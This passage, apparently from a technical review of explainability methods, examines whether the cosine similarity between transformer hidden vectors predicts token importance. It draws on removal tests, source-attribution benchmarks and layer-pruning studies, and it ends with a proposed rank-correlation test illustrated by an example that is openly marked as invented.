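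Masking parts of the image gives more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues found that hiding the half of the patches most similar to CLS did not reduce a ViT's accuracy, while hiding the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The high scores on the background were therefore a misleading measure of patch importance for that classifier, regardless of where the object's outline was.

The noise in the planted-object images carries no information about the class, so an inverted map cannot reflect real evidence in the background patches. It may still reflect what the final vectors contain, since attention can copy the object's information to a noise position. The score would then be correct for the final vector at that position, but the evidence would have come from a different patch.

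## Whether removing the most similar tokens changes the output

A removal test would check the influence assumption directly, but no published study appears to have run one on the same-position score or the summary-to-token score. The evidence therefore has to come from related scores, methods that trace an answer to its source, and experiments on layers.

Two of the most closely related studies do not establish whether removing the most similar tokens changes the output. Abbasi and colleagues tested the head reading but not cosine similarity, and Rahulamathavan and colleagues tested PLEX's trained network but not the raw distances.

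Parola, Sabet Jahromi and colleagues used a score closer to the plain one in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*. For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, they first kept only the token whose final vector had the highest cosine similarity to the final CLS vector, then lowered the threshold step by step to add more tokens. They ran the classifier on each version of the text. A token's score is a weighted average over the versions, counting 1 where the token is present and 0 where it is absent. Each version contains every token of the smaller ones, so the scores rank tokens in the same order as cosine similarity, apart from ties.

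On film reviews with BERT, words that human annotators had marked as relevant had an average cosine score of 0.735, compared with 0.341 for other words. SHAP separated the two groups much more clearly, with averages of 0.583 and 0.030. The cosine ranking therefore contains some information about which words people find relevant. But this tests plausibility, and Parola and colleagues did not measure whether removing the top-ranked words changed the prediction more than removing other words.

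*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scores tokens by dot products with their input embeddings and tests the scores by masking tokens. However, it first propagates the answer's output vector back through the layers to the input, so its results are weak evidence about the plain similarity score, which skips that step.

### Similarity as a way to find sources

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the only removal test of a similarity method on text. It compares four ways of finding the part of a document that a language model's response is based on. Hidden-state similarity, from Phukan and colleagues, matches the hidden vectors of response tokens and document tokens. Text-embedding similarity takes the cosine between OpenAI's embeddings of each source and the response. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, reruns the model and fits a linear model to the effects.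 The fourth method is the paper's own, also called TokenShapley.

Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for Llama 3.1 8B and the second for Mistral 7B. The ContextCite results are for the largest number of random deletions tested.

| Dataset and measure | Hidden-state similarity | Text-embedding similarity | ContextCite | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, accuracy (%) | 83.9 / 80.7 | 53.4 | – | 92.5 / 92.2 |
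| Verifiability-Granular, accuracy (%) | 70.8 / 71.3 | 70.1 | – | 82.2 / 84.8 |
| KV Retrieval, accuracy (%) | 91.0 / 73.4 | 57.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Natural Questions, F1 for the top five sentences | 0.178 | 0.094 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, fall in log-probability | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.38 / 1.48 | 1.01 / 1.33 |

The first four rows show whether a method finds the labelled source, and only the last reports a removal test. Xiao and colleagues had the models summarise 1,000 news articles, removed the sentences that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability of the same summary fell. If the logarithms are natural, falls of 0.72 and 0.30 multiply the summary's probability by about 0.49 and 0.74, while removing the sentences ContextCite chose multiplied it by about 0.25 and 0.23.

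Similarity therefore missed much of the influential text. On Mistral, the sentences chosen using the model's own hidden vectors were less influential than those chosen using OpenAI's embeddings, which contain no information about how Mistral works. ContextCite has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to the same kind of removal effect, but TokenShapley doesn't fit its scores this way and also beat both similarity methods. Xiao and colleagues report no random baseline, so we can't tell whether the fall of 0.30 is larger than removing random sentences would cause.

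KV Retrieval isolates copying by asking the model to return the value for one key from a document that lists randomly generated keys and values. A plain text search would find the source every time, but hidden-state similarity failed in 9% of cases with Llama and 27% with Mistral, so it is unreliable even when the output repeats the input exactly. One likely reason is that random strings break into short pieces that recur throughout the list.

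None of the datasets isolates answers that need inference, such as working out someone's age at death from two dates. QuoteSum and Natural Questions are built around text taken from the source, and the news summaries mix copied phrases with new wording. Hidden-state similarity did badly on the summaries, which fits the idea that it depends on copying, but this result can't be compared directly with the one on KV Retrieval because the two used different measures.

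TokenShapley also depends on the response copying tokens from the document. For each document token, it stores a vector for the text before that token. It then finds stored vectors similar to the vector for the text before a response token, and gives positive credit only if the document token and the response token are identical. Its scores measure the effect of deleting entries from this lookup table, not of deleting text from the language model's prompt. Its success suggests that similarity works better when both the context and the next token have to match, at least where the response reuses the document's words.

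The hidden-state results also vary between studies. Xiao and colleagues reran the experiment with Mistral and a third model, Yi-6B, and measured accuracy 6 to 16 percentage points lower than Phukan and colleagues had reported. They attribute some of the errors to small misalignments in token boundaries.

A source can also agree with an answer without having produced it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages a model had retrieved, then asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had answered from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could decide, depending on the model. They then used a separate model to judge how well the passages supported each claim. On all six models tested, this support identified answers from memory no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B,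 answers from memory even had higher average support from the passages they cited than answers based on the passages did (0.329 compared with 0.214). Support is a different measure from cosine similarity, but using either to judge importance means inferring influence from agreement.

### Small changes with large effects

The strongest theoretical result on cosine similarity and removal concerns layers. Researchers who want to make a language model smaller often remove the layers that change the direction of its vectors least. In a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, examine the score behind this practice:

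score of a layer = 1 − cos(vector entering the layer, vector leaving the layer)

They average the score over all tokens and texts. A score near zero means that the layer barely turns the vectors.

The layer with the lowest score in a model can provably still be essential. For any dataset of distinct texts and any positive number ε, there is a decoder that labels every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly ε. Removing that layer makes every label wrong.

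In the proof, a later layer amplifies a small change made by an earlier one. Suppose the head reads only the second coordinate, and a positive value gives the correct label. A layer receives (10, −0.1) and adds 0.2 to the second coordinate, producing (10, 0.1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.9998. A later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000, so the final vector is (10, 100). Without the first layer, it would be (10, −100), and the label would be wrong. Another layer could change the first coordinate from 10 to −10, which almost reverses the vector's direction but doesn't affect the label. The proof gives the other layers higher scores by having them change coordinates that the head doesn't read.

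Hinostroza and colleagues also removed single layers from trained models, because a proof that such a model exists does not show that training produces one. In OLMo, layer 16 had a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. On ARC-C, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell to chance. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy after removing it was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing higher-scoring layers therefore tended to reduce accuracy more, but in OLMo the score explains only about 2% of the variation in accuracy changes.

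Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Matching the exact rank is a strict test, and a random ranking of 28 layers would fail it 96.4% of the time. Their rate of large errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

The same mechanism applies to tokens. A token can make a small change to the vector at another position, which later layers amplify in a direction unrelated to the token's embedding. Its summary-to-token score would then be low even though deleting it changes the output. Unused coordinates are also a problem for tokens, as with "film" in "film not good". The correlations for layers don't establish how often either happens with tokens, because removing a layer removes a computation at every position, while removing a token removes one input.

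Researchers who prune layers take a high cosine between the vectors before and after a layer as a sign that the layer is unimportant, whereas under the same-position score, a high cosine between the vectors before and after all the layers is a sign that the token is important. The weak correlations undermine the pruning researchers' interpretation, but they aren't evidence for the one behind the same-position score.

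### How a removal test can mislead

The result of a removal test depends on how the researcher removes the tokens. Deleting words can make the text ungrammatical, and replacing their embeddings with zeros or padding can give the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary decoders never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information, whereas a model trained with a mask token learns what the mask means. BERT has such a token, but its training masks only a small part of each text, so a review that is 90% masks is unusual for BERT too. A large drop in the output may reflect the damaged input more than the importance of the missing words.

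One precaution is to repeat the test with another kind of removal. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) used padding tokens instead of zeros. Its own methods remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and with Llama and Qwen they kept their ranking relative to the competing methods. Another is to retrain the model on texts with the top-ranked tokens masked, as in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). Retraining makes the masked texts familiar, but the new model may rely on different words from the original.

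Special tokens can distort the comparison as well, which is why Cunningham and Muça Cirone left attention sinks out of their main tests.

Redundancy makes important tokens look unimportant when a test deletes them one at a time. If a review calls a film "dull and boring", deleting either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged because the other is enough to support it. A similarity score that ranks both words highly would then do badly in the test, although deleting both might reverse the prediction. Retraining the model without the deleted word doesn't solve this, because the model can learn to rely on the one that remains.

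Abbas and colleagues found the same problem with retrieved passages. They tried to detect answers that came from the model's memory by removing one passage at a time and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. This scored between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a passage has little effect when another passage, or the model's memory, supplies the same answer. Their own method avoids the problem of duplicate passages by replacing every copy of a fact at once.

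The effect of removing a word can also depend on which other words remain. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several explanation methods highlighted "positive" or a nearby word but missed the full phrase. Without "very little", the word "positive" suggests the wrong label.

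A token may be necessary without being sufficient. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measured both properties for the tokens in a model's written reasoning. A token is necessary if removing its contribution from the full reasoning changes the answer, and sufficient if inserting its hidden vector into a run without the reasoning changes the answer. The two measures captured largely different aspects of importance, so a score could do well in a deletion test and badly in one that keeps only the top tokens, as NormXLogit did on MultiNLI.

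### How much information remains

Huang and Chan mainly study a bias in tests that use the scores themselves to decide how much text to keep. In these tests, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more tokens, which helps preserve the output even if the ranking is poor.

The effect was large for Llama on IMDB reviews, where random scores kept 80 words on average and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 on the measure that rewards preserving the output, higher than six of the seven real methods.

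Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

new score of token i = (old score of token i)^α

Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, averaging 0.41. For a target of 0.6, α is 0.5 and the new scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The order stays the same, but the test now keeps 60% of the tokens on average. Using the same target for every method makes the comparison fairer, and Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

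After the correction, random scores were the worst at preserving the output in both models tested. But when the test removed high-scoring tokens instead, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods in one model and two in the other. Most methods beat random scores only for targets above about 0.5. A similarity score that did no better than random in such a test would therefore not be unusually bad, although it would still be a poor explanation.

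The average cosine depends on the offset shared by a model's vectors. If a test used raw cosines as the probabilities of keeping tokens, a model with a large offset would keep more text for reasons unrelated to importance. Removing the same number of tokens for each method avoids this problem, but does not fully equalise the information lost, because three tokens may be three separate words or three pieces of one name.

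### A test of the plain score

A reader with access to a model's internal vectors could test the plain score. They would first choose a few hundred texts and decide which score to use, whether to centre the vectors, and whether to take absolute values. They would then compute every token's score, delete the tokens one at a time, and rerun the model after each deletion. The model should recompute its attention weights on each run, because words like "not" may affect the output mainly through those weights.

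The change in the output should be a change in logits, since probabilities hardly move when the model is very confident. For a classifier with two labels, a suitable measure is the margin, which is the logit of the predicted label minus the logit of the other label. The last step is to rank the tokens of each text by score and by the size of the change in the margin, and to calculate the rank correlation:

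ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of token i and n is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones.

The same calculation is needed with tokens removed in random order, by the length of their input embeddings, and by their rarity in general text. Similarity is useful only if it beats the last two, because both are available without running the model.

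For example, a model might label the five-token review "hardly a gripping film." negative with a margin of 2.0. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Token | Summary-to-token score | Embedding length | Uses per million words | Margin after deletion | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.05 | 1.2 | 20 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| a | 0.12 | 0.8 | 20,000 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| gripping | 0.31 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
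| film | 0.22 | 1.4 | 300 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| . | 0.18 | 0.7 | 40,000 | 2.0 | 0 |

Ranked by how much removing them changes the output, the tokens are "hardly", "gripping", "film", "a" and the full stop. Ranked by similarity, they are "gripping", "film", the full stop, "a" and "hardly". The squared differences in rank, in the first order, are 16, 1, 1, 0 and 4. They total 22, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. Ranking by embedding length instead gives a correlation of 0.70, ranking by rarity gives 0.90, and random ranking gives 0 on average.

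The correlation for similarity rises to 0.80 without "hardly", and to 1 without the full stop as well. The score may therefore work for ordinary words but fail for negation and punctuation. Even for the remaining four tokens, however, it adds nothing to embedding length and rarity, which also rank them perfectly.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) includes a measure that records only whether removing the top-ranked token changes the predicted label. Similarity, length and rarity all rank "gripping" first, but deleting it leaves the label negative. The margin falls by 1.2, slightly less than the average of 1.22 for a token chosen at random. Rarity has a correlation of 0.90 but gives a lower rank to the one word whose removal reverses the prediction, which is a reason to report both the correlation and whether the label changes.

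One text is not enough to draw a conclusion. With five tokens, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time. The correlations should be averaged over many texts, and the comparison with each baseline should use the difference within each text.

Single deletions also miss redundancy and some interactions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence as the effect of removing tokens and describes a measure that covers groups of tokens. The measure removes many random sets of tokens from a text, adds up the scores of the remaining tokens each time, and correlates these totals with the probability of the original output. In a review that calls a film "dull and boring", some of the random sets would contain both adjectives, so the measure would include the effect of removing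 them together.

The results should then be averaged separately for texts with and without negation, and the whole analysis should be repeated without punctuation. For a model that writes answers, the correlation should also be calculated separately for input tokens that reappear in the answer and those that do not, because a high correlation for repeated tokens may show only that the score detects copying.

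The result would support the influence assumption for the model tested if similarity predicted changes in the output clearly better than both embedding length and rarity did, whether the researcher deleted or replaced the tokens. The advantage would also need to appear in texts with negation and among tokens that the output did not repeat. A correlation near zero, or one no stronger than rarity's, would count against the score. If the advantage appeared only for repeated tokens, the score would be useful for tracing quotations but not for explaining a classifier. If the advantage disappeared only in texts with negation, the score could still help to find content words, but users could not trust a low score to mean that a word was unimportant.
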